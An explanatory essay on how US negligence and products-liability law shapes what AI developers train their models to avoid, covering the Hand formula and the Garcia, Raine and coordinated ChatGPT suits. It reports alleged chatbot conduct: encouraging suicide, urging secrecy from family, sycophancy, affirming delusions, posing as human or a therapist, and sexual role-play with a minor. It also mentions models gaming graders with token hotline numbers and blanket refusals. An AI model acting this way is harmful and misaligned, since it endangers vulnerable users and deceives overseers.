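# Negligence law and what AI developers train their models to avoid

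## How negligence law judges what a developer should have done

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets someone who has been wrongfully injured sue whoever caused the injury and recover money. In the United States, judges have built most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. Negligence is its most general branch. A defendant is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take, and this failure harms someone to whom they owed care. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, though it could well be negligent to do so far above the speed limit on a winding residential road.

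The same rules cover companies that develop AI models, although nobody wrote the rules with AI in mind. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. No statute specifies in detail how models must behave, but court rulings, settlements and liability bills provide some guidance by identifying behaviours for which a developer may have to pay. An alignment specification is an account of how a model should behave, which a developer uses to train and test it. When that account comes from legal pressure, it is a de facto specification, and its content depends on how courts decide what a careful developer would have done.

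### What an injured person has to prove

Lawyers usually split a negligence claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that each is more likely true than not (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people in a given way. The duty is very broad for bodily injury and property damage. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A developer may therefore owe care to a stranger who has never opened its chatbot. The duty is narrower for other harms. Courts rarely compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, and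 they are wary of claims for emotional distress alone. They also disagree about harm that a third party commits with the defendant's product. Some have shielded gun makers from such claims, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in the same way. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects online services from suits over what their users post, may be a further obstacle. Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers a chatbot's answers, since the system itself generates them.

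Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, and most of the difficulty in AI cases lies there.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of harm. Choi thinks a developer could not easily argue that its model's behaviour was too strange to foresee, because only the general nature of the harm must be foreseeable, and whoever releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible for it. The but-for part can be harder to prove. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model then gave someone advice that led to an injury, the plaintiff has to show that the tests would have changed something, for example by leading the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard. The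 legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats this as a reason to prefer strict liability, which makes defendants liable for harm they cause however careful they were. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement once the carelessness is plain. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This answers much of Weil's worry, though plaintiffs still depend on how lenient the judge is.

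Damage means that somebody was harmed. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Likewise, a developer that recklessly releases a model is not liable in tort if the model harms no one.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

The best-known statement of what reasonable care demands comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York Harbor without her attendant, who had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon. A tug's crew adjusted her lines while moving other barges, six barges broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller holed the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were at hand and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. Was her owner careless in leaving her unattended? The judge, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*,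 wrote that the answer depends on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand applied his formula without figures. He reasoned that in a crowded harbour, in the short days of a wartime January, an accident was likely enough that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

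In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim point out that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one that economists of law now use under his name. The modern test compares the cost of an extra precaution with how much it reduces the expected harm. Two invented examples, which value each life at $10 million, show how the modern test applies to AI.

Suppose a chatbot safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents ten expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, it prevents $100 million in harm, five times its cost, so a reasonable developer would install it.

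A second precaution costs $50 million and halves a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. A million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, so lowering the probability by 1 in 20,000 saves 50 expected lives, or $500 million, which is ten times the precaution's cost. A reasonable developer takes this precaution too, and by this arithmetic it is better value than the first.

The examples differ in who could sue and in what evidence is available. Without the chatbot safeguard, about ten families a year would have a possible claim. Without the catastrophe precaution, the odds are 9,999 to 1 that no disaster occurs and no one sues, and a developer that did cause one could pay only a small fraction of $10 trillion. An expert can estimate *P* from the record of deaths that recur every year. The catastrophe precaution is worth its price as long as the original probability exceeds 1 in 100,000,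 but nobody can currently measure the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely.

*B* includes both the engineering cost of a precaution and any usefulness the precaution destroys. Ramakrishnan describes a developer considering fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, so that nobody can use its model to cause a pandemic. The same training would make the model less useful for legitimate biology. He counts it in negligence's favour that courts can weigh such benefits to outsiders, which strict liability would leave out.

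Juries do not usually see the formula. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and leaves the weighing to them.

### How courts fill in "reasonable"

Because the word is so open, courts rely on outside evidence, most naturally what others in the trade do. Hand also wrote the classic ruling on how far that evidence goes. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had sheltered, partly because of an earlier forecast. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*,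 Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

An AI developer therefore cannot clear itself of negligence merely by showing that its competitors skip the same test. Once one competitor has installed a cheap safeguard that works, plaintiffs can use that fact against the others. But Choi thinks courts would expect a developer to know only the commonly used techniques of its field, not to build in cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. This line may be hard to draw for alignment methods, because they can go from a research paper to common use within months.

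Published standards can also help a court decide what was reasonable. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tugboat ruling to argue that such standards already carry legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. Choi is more doubtful about this framework. It lists broad values such as safety, fairness and privacy, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts lack agreed ways to measure those values. A plaintiff's lawyer could make little use of it against a developer that had written a policy on each value.

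Violating a statute is stronger evidence of negligence. If a legislature has forbidden something to protect people from a certain harm, and a defendant does it and causes that harm, many courts treat the violation itself as proof that the defendant breached the duty of care. Lawyers call this doctrine negligence per se, and traffic laws are the usual example. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that, unless the legislature provides otherwise, courts typically regard obeying the regulations as necessary for reasonable care but not sufficient.

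Where no statute or settled custom exists, the parties call experts. This is difficult for people suing AI developers because much of the relevant expertise is within the companies they are suing. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the independent testing organisations and may still hold shares in those developers. The organisations also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models, Ramakrishnan notes.

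### Products liability and the status of software

Plaintiffs who sue AI developers rarely rely on negligence alone. They also bring claims under products liability, the rules for makers and sellers of defective products, which are partly strict and partly like negligence. The claim that matters most for AI is design defect, a flaw in the plan of the product rather than an error in making one unit. Courts have two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. This looks much like Hand's formula, but the burden of proof can differ. Under California's jury instruction, once the plaintiff has shown that the design was a substantial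 factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The consumer-expectations test suits a user harmed by their own chatbot, but it does less for bystanders. A plaintiff injured by a fertiliser bomb sued the fertiliser's manufacturer, and a federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 1998 because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A claim by a victim of a chatbot user's violence could fail for the same reason. Negligence takes into account everyone whom the defendant's conduct foreseeably endangers, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

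All of this applies only if an AI model is a product, which is an open question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. Services fall under ordinary negligence. Recent decisions are split. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, in litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California treated some platform features as products, while a California state judge refused to do so and let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* compares that verdict to the beginning of the tobacco litigation.

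The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide in which a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to go forward. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) stresses that the ruling treats the app as a product on the condition that the alleged defect arises from its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads the case as a sign that courts are extending an analysis centred on function and design from social media to AI systems. OpenAI resists this approach and describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", a label that the National Law Review said in May 2026 would be decisive if a court accepted it. Legislatures may settle the matter first. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would do so in that state.

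Even if AI models clearly counted as products, products liability would leave gaps, because it covers only products that a firm sells or distributes commercially. Negligence can also cover harm done with a model stolen from a poorly guarded server, and harm to outsiders from a model that its developer runs in-house.

### Judging the firm or judging the model

Courts in these cases consider both the developer's conduct and the model's behaviour, and arguments about AI liability often confuse the two. The developer's conduct includes what it tested, how it trained the model, when it released it, and whether it monitored use. The model's behaviour is what it said to a particular user on a particular occasion. A model can say something terrible even if its developer was careful, and may never hurt anyone even if its developer was careless.

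Negligence law judges a developer's conduct, while design defect law judges the finished product, and Ramakrishnan doubts that the product approach fits how models are made. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of a design, so a plaintiff can attack a prompt that tells the model to please the user. But most of a model's dispositions come from an automated search through vast numbers of possible settings. If the complaint is that the developer failed to discover a harmful tendency before release, asking jurors about "an alternative design" addresses testing only indirectly. Defenders of products liability, including the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, answer that plaintiffs can cite choices about training data and testing to support a design claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but says that treating the model as a product will still sometimes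 distort what those choices mean.

Ramakrishnan would still let a model's behaviour count as evidence of negligence in some cases. Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer carelessness from certain kinds of accident alone. He proposes a version for AI: if a model plainly malfunctions, say by encouraging a user to kill himself or by endorsing an obviously psychotic belief, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further proof of breach. No court has to adopt this. If courts did, the effect on developers would be considerable, because the recognised malfunctions would in effect be a list of behaviours to train out of a model, whereas a standard of conduct only requires a firm to look hard for whatever problems might be there.

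There is also disagreement about whom to compare the defendant with. By default, courts compare it with an ordinary reasonable firm in the same position. *Operational Agency* (2026) adapts this standard into a "reasonable AI developer" who must use an expert's superior knowledge. It also counts the choice of training constraints as evidence of whether the developer took care.

Choi thinks a professional standard would arguably fit better, and the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed one modeled on medicine. Doctors meet their duty if they follow an established practice of their profession, even one that most of their colleagues reject. Choi reasons that AI practice changes quickly and experts disagree, so a jury has no consensus to apply. Under a professional standard, developers would also have to testify in court about their customs, and courts could still find obviously unacceptable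 practices negligent. But the standard gives custom the authority that Hand denied it in the tugboat case. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so if all of them neglect a precaution, neglecting it is the custom.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, applies the test to the algorithm itself. An algorithm would be negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone who does the same activity, humans and AI together. If people drive 90 million miles with four accidents per million, and AI systems drive 10 million with one per million, the combined rate is 3.7, and a system with a rate of 3.9 fails. If the shares of driving were reversed, the combined rate would be 1.3, and a system with a rate of 2 would fail even though it is twice as safe as a human. The standard gets stricter as AI improves, which is what Diamantis wants.

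Comparing an AI system's incident rate with that of humans works for cars because miles and crashes are easy to count. For a chatbot that serves as tutor, friend and confidant in a single conversation, it is much less clear what to count or which humans to compare it with. A catastrophe that has never happened also has no incident rate. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't use statistics, in which courts would check whether a developer built specific features for human involvement into its AI agents. It argues that most judges and juries lack the expertise to evaluate outputs.

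### From a lawsuit to a training run

A legal standard changes a model only if someone trains or instructs the model differently. That process often starts with the complaint, long before a verdict. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal ideas, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", its tendency to flatter and agree. Because these allegations describe behaviour, a company's lawyers can pass them to its engineers almost unchanged.

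Legal and policy staff judge the company's legal exposure and help write a rule, perhaps that the model should stay kind to a user whose beliefs show signs of psychosis but should not affirm those beliefs. Engineers can add the rule to the system prompt the same day. To change the model's dispositions more deeply, they need to train it on conversations in which a user voices delusions and the replies follow the rule. They may also build a grader, often a second model with a scoring guide, to score the first model's replies, so that further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Before release, they test the new model on a separate set of conversations to measure how often it still breaks the rule, and someone decides what failure rate is tolerable.

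At each of these steps, developers may fail to learn what the law requires. Parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and a final judgment can take years or decades. A settlement may change what a company does without showing its competitors what they must do. Jury verdicts often add little, because jurors typically give a single answer on breach and causation together. The public then learns that the defendant was careless but not which precaution would have been enough. Fathom adds that the field will have changed so much by the time a case ends that the outcome probably won't show companies what reasonable care requires at that point. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less pessimistic, since the threat of long litigation can itself influence what companies do.

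A developer may also respond to the law in ways that serve users poorly. The rule that best protects it in court may be to have the model flatly refuse to discuss a subject, which leaves many users worse off but gives none of them a reason to sue. Graders score what appears in the transcript, so a model may learn to recite a crisis-line number and then continue much as before.

A developer that tests for a dangerous tendency and finds one has produced a document that plaintiffs can use to prove it knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages, money awarded beyond compensation to punish or deter. This gives developers a reason not to look, which Ramakrishnan regards as one of the worst features of tort liability for AI, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. Test records can also be a firm's best defence.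 In its answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI relied on its tests of GPT-4o, including tests on users' mental health, which it said the model had passed.

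## The suits over self-harm by chatbot users

Since 2024, families of people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots have sued the developers. Their suits contain the most detailed account so far of how a careful company would have trained its model, though most of it comes from plaintiffs' lawyers and very little from judges.

### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

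Character.AI is an app whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III installed it in April 2023, when he was 14, and spent most of his time with characters drawn from *Game of Thrones*. One professed love for him and asked him to stay faithful to it, and another engaged in sexual role-play. Over the following months he kept to his bedroom, quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the first character. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to it right now. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

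His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety policies. Google later supplied their start-up with computing power. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those against Google (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling establishes none of the facts.

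Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty, because the law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway agreed that the company had no custody of Sewell. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. Garcia's allegations met this test. She had cited warnings from Google employees that people would read too much into the words of such systems, and Conway accepted these as signs that the defendants knew of the danger. Now that several deaths are on record, a developer would find it much harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

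Conway treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent material. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats product status as a question that the case left open.

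This line is hard to apply to a language model. Conway treated the human mannerisms as design, although they consisted of words, such as "Uhm" and a written stutter. Apparently, a habit that appears across thousands of conversations can be a design choice even though each instance is a sentence. A tendency to agree with users would then seem to qualify as well, but she did not say how far the reasoning extends.

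Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts had thrown out earlier suits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the company argued that Garcia's suit was like these and would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games without explaining what made them alike. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas, and she doubted that a language model's output does so in the relevant sense. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question of whether a platform still makes an expressive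 choice of its own when it lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

Free-speech advocates disliked this part of the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, calls the analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope. The warning seems fair, since Conway only postponed the question and another court could rule against plaintiffs.

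Conway also allowed some narrower claims that relate more directly to how a model behaves. Garcia alleged deceptive trade practices because characters insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. She also alleged negligence per se under a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for viewers under 16. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

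The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, as Rinkerman notes. Character Technologies and Google settled four related cases from New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. Because no jury decided whether the company had been careless, other developers can learn one trial judge's view of duty from *Garcia*, but not which precautions would have been enough.

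### What the Raines say OpenAI did wrong

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). They allege that over several months ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, and that by the end he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. According to the suit, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him in detail, sometimes after adding a message about crisis services, and offered to draft his suicide note. They say that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the evidence hidden. They also say it compared itself favourably with his brother, claiming that his brother had met only the version of Adam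 that Adam chose to show.

The complaint has seven counts. Two allege defective design and failure to warn under strict liability, and two allege the same in negligence. The other three are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets the parents pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself. The negligence counts could still proceed if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, because only the strict liability counts require it to be a product.

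In the negligence count on design, the Raines accuse OpenAI of building a system that put engagement ahead of safety, giving the model conflicting safety instructions, ranking suicide prevention too low, and rushing the model to market.

The Raines' accusation about engagement is that OpenAI chose several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make users emotionally dependent. The model stored personal details in a memory that OpenAI had switched on by default. It wrote in the first person about understanding Adam and being there for him, flattered him, and invited him to say more when he confided in it.

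The Raines argue that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave, contained conflicting instructions. It required the model to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources. According to the Raines, it also required the model to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. They argue that the model therefore could not act on months of evidence that Adam was in danger. If a court accepted this, OpenAI could be negligent in how it drafted the Model Spec, whether or not the model followed it.

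On ranking, the Raines point out that the model refused requests for copyrighted text but was instructed only to "take extra care" with suicide. OpenAI's own filter had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, yet no system ended the conversations. In Hand's terms, this is an argument that *B* was low, because OpenAI already had a mechanism for stopping a conversation and only had to apply it to a graver danger, whereas the tugboat owner had to buy a radio. But the comparison with copyright makes the plaintiffs' case look slightly stronger than it is. Wrongly refusing to print song lyrics does the user almost no harm, while cutting off a person in despair could do real harm, which must also be counted in *B*.

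The Raines base their accusation of haste on press reports that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before an event at Google, and squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. They also criticise the quality of the tests. They infer from a document that OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. This weakens OpenAI's reliance on the tests that GPT-4o passed, because Adam used it in long conversations.

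The Raines argue that "a reasonable company exercising ordinary care" would have written consistent safety rules, tested the model thoroughly before release, built in hard stops for conversations about suicide, verified users' ages and offered parental controls. They also ask for an injunction requiring OpenAI to alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, hard-code refusals on suicide methods, and accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

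### Turning the allegations into training targets

Some of the allegations concern age checks, parental controls and alerts, which engineers can build around a model without changing it. Others describe the model's own behaviour, and a developer could turn those into rules, training examples and tests. The suits that a California judge grouped with the Raines' in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) add more allegations, and the plaintiffs' petition sets out the faults that the suits allege in common.

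| What plaintiffs allege the chatbot did | What a developer would train it to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gave details of suicide methods, sometimes after a crisis message | Refuse them for the whole conversation, however the user rephrases the request | *Raine* |
| Carried on as normal after signs of a suicide attempt | Treat the signs as an emergency, direct the user to people who can help, and end or redirect the conversation | *Raine* |
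| Presented suicidal thoughts as reasonable | Acknowledge the pain without endorsing suicide or praising the reasoning | *Raine* |
| Set itself above the user's family and advised secrecy | Encourage contact with family, friends and clinicians | *Raine* |
| Assumed innocent intent with each new message | Judge risk from earlier messages and stored memories as well | *Raine* |
| Affirmed delusions and distorted beliefs | Decline to affirm them, and question them gently | San Francisco Superior Court |
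| Passed over moments when users voiced doubts | Notice the doubt and build on it | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Claimed to be human or a licensed therapist | State plainly that it is an AI system without a licence | *Garcia* |
| Engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | Refuse when there are signs that the user is a minor | *Garcia* |

Some of these targets conflict. The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically once it turns to methods of suicide, and they fault it for continuing to talk when Adam mentioned suicide. The petition in the San Francisco proceeding alleges that ChatGPT left users "unsupported in critical moments" and failed to build on their ambivalence, which a model can hardly do after it has ended the conversation. A developer might settle on a model that stops helping with self-harm but keeps replying briefly and steers the user towards a person.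 Nobody yet knows whether a jury would consider that reasonable care or would prefer that the model end the conversation.

Training a model not to foster dependence is harder than training it not to give dangerous information. A grader can check one reply for details of a self-harm method. But a single offer to listen is kind, and the Raines treat the same offer as manipulation when it recurs through hundreds of messages a day. To measure dependence, a developer would have to score conversations over weeks and decide how much reliance on a chatbot is too much, which the complaints don't specify.

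### OpenAI's defences and the replies

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. According to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025), the company attributed Adam's actions to his own misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

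The Raines had already alleged in their complaint that Adam used ChatGPT in a reasonably foreseeable way. In Californian product liability cases, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will have difficulty showing this, because its filter was detecting the misuse as it happened, and the Raines quote Altman as acknowledging that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The ban on self-harm use in OpenAI's terms also suggests that the company foresaw such use. The terms may still help OpenAI reduce the award, since a jury can assign part of the fault to the user.

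OpenAI also disputes causation. It says that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If true, these facts make it harder to prove that he would have lived but for the chatbot. The Raines answer that the design was a "substantial factor" in his death, a test that can be met even if there were other causes. They call the crisis messages perfunctory because the model went on to answer his questions. On this view, the referrals also count against OpenAI, because they show that the model repeatedly detected the danger and kept answering. A developer that trained its model only to add a hotline number would have little protection.

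The National Law Review expects OpenAI to invoke the First Amendment and Section 230 too. Plaintiffs answer both defences in much the same way, by saying that they are suing over human-like design, persistent memory and features that prolong engagement. Mondaq describes this as an attempt to place their claims outside Section 230. The Raines add that California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and that a human who had written what ChatGPT wrote would face prosecution. The state can evidently punish some words of this kind, but the word "deliberately" is an obstacle because the company or someone in it would have to have had that intention.

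If courts accepted the speech defence in full, negligence law could stop covering many of the behaviours in the table, because they consist of what a model writes. It would probably still cover age checks, parental controls and warnings. Developers would then have a much stronger legal reason to restrict who uses a chatbot than to change how it talks.

### Where the California proceeding stands

The cases are now coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The request for coordination covered eight suits, five over deaths and three by users who survived. OpenAI supported it, and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026 a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request and added four later suits, for a total of twelve. He left out a thirteenth because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*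 (2025) describes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, so age checks and parental controls would not address every claim.

His order suspended all the cases, including further proceedings on whether the complaints state valid claims, until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August 2026, when he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant.

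On 14 October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four new suits in San Francisco, which the group expects to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026) describes one of them as a negligence suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. A ruling on the pleadings in this proceeding would carry more weight than *Garcia* because it would govern every coordinated case and a state appeals court could review it.

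### A jury finds software design negligent

A verdict against social media companies shows how a jury may respond to claims like these. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who had used both platforms since childhood.

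Her case was the first of a series of test trials that Judge Carolyn Kuhl was expected to oversee, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. Kuhl is the state judge who had declined to treat the platforms as products, so the jury found against the companies without anyone deciding that software is a product. A jury could also find against OpenAI even if the courts accepted that ChatGPT is a service.

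The Raines also seek punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes conscious disregard for others' safety. The Raines accuse OpenAI of such disregard, citing the flagged messages and the warnings from its safety staff.

One verdict does not bind other courts, and $6 million is a trivial sum for Meta. But Crowell & Moring count thousands of claims in the parallel federal litigation alone, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. The analogy to chatbots is imperfect. Section 230 forces social media plaintiffs to separate a platform's design from its users' posts. A chatbot's developer cannot attribute the chatbot's words to an outside author, which makes negligence easier to argue in that respect. The speech defence may be stronger, though, because the harm came through words and not through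 a feature such as endless scrolling.

### California's companion-chatbot law

Plaintiffs in California can also use a statute, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), for injuries since 1 January 2026. It regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant like ChatGPT is not limited to those purposes, though OpenAI could still dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

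The law bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

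Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue under it for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A plaintiff can also plead the violation as negligence per se. In California this creates only a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The Unfair Competition Law also lets plaintiffs sue over a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The Raines brought such a claim based on the felony statute on encouraging suicide. They could not cite SB 243 because the governor signed it two months after they sued.

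SB 243 is clearer than negligence law but requires less of developers. It requires a protocol and a referral, and it does not mention flattery, emotional dependence or advice to keep secrets from one's family. A developer can meet the requirement for reminders to minors with just a timer. Complying does not protect a company from a negligence suit, because the statute preserves duties under other laws. A company could publish a protocol, refer every suicidal user to a hotline, and still face most of the allegations in *Raine*.

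### The states sue over deception

In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman. The complaint alleges that Altman personally directed the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT as used in Florida. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. These suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but nine separate state courts will consider many of the same claims.

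Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. Like the private suits, the states cite sycophancy, hurried testing, guardrails that were easy to get around, and replies that encouraged suicide or delusions. They also cite dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and children's data, and Iowa adds a separate count about autonomous agents. The states describe OpenAI's nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and its age ratings of 12 and 13 as parts of a façade.

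A deception claim compares the product with what the company said about it. The state does not usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so the hardest element of *Raine* falls away, and penalties can accumulate with each violation. *New Mexico v. Meta* shows how large they can become. In March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, and it imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law, more than sixty times the award in *K.G.M.*

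The effect on training is less certain. A developer that advertises safeguards for teenagers has to make sure its model keeps to them in long conversations, or the advertisement becomes evidence against it. It could also promise less. An attorney general has less to compare with the model's behaviour when the specification is vague, so this kind of suit may discourage developers from publishing their specifications at all.

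## What OpenAI and Character.AI changed after they were sued

Within five weeks of the Raines' suit, OpenAI gave parents controls over their teenagers' accounts. Within nine weeks it had also retrained ChatGPT's default model and revised the Model Spec. A year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the company announced that minors could no longer chat freely with its characters. These changes are the best evidence so far on whether liability alters how developers train their models, but both companies were also under other pressures to make them.

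### The sequence of changes

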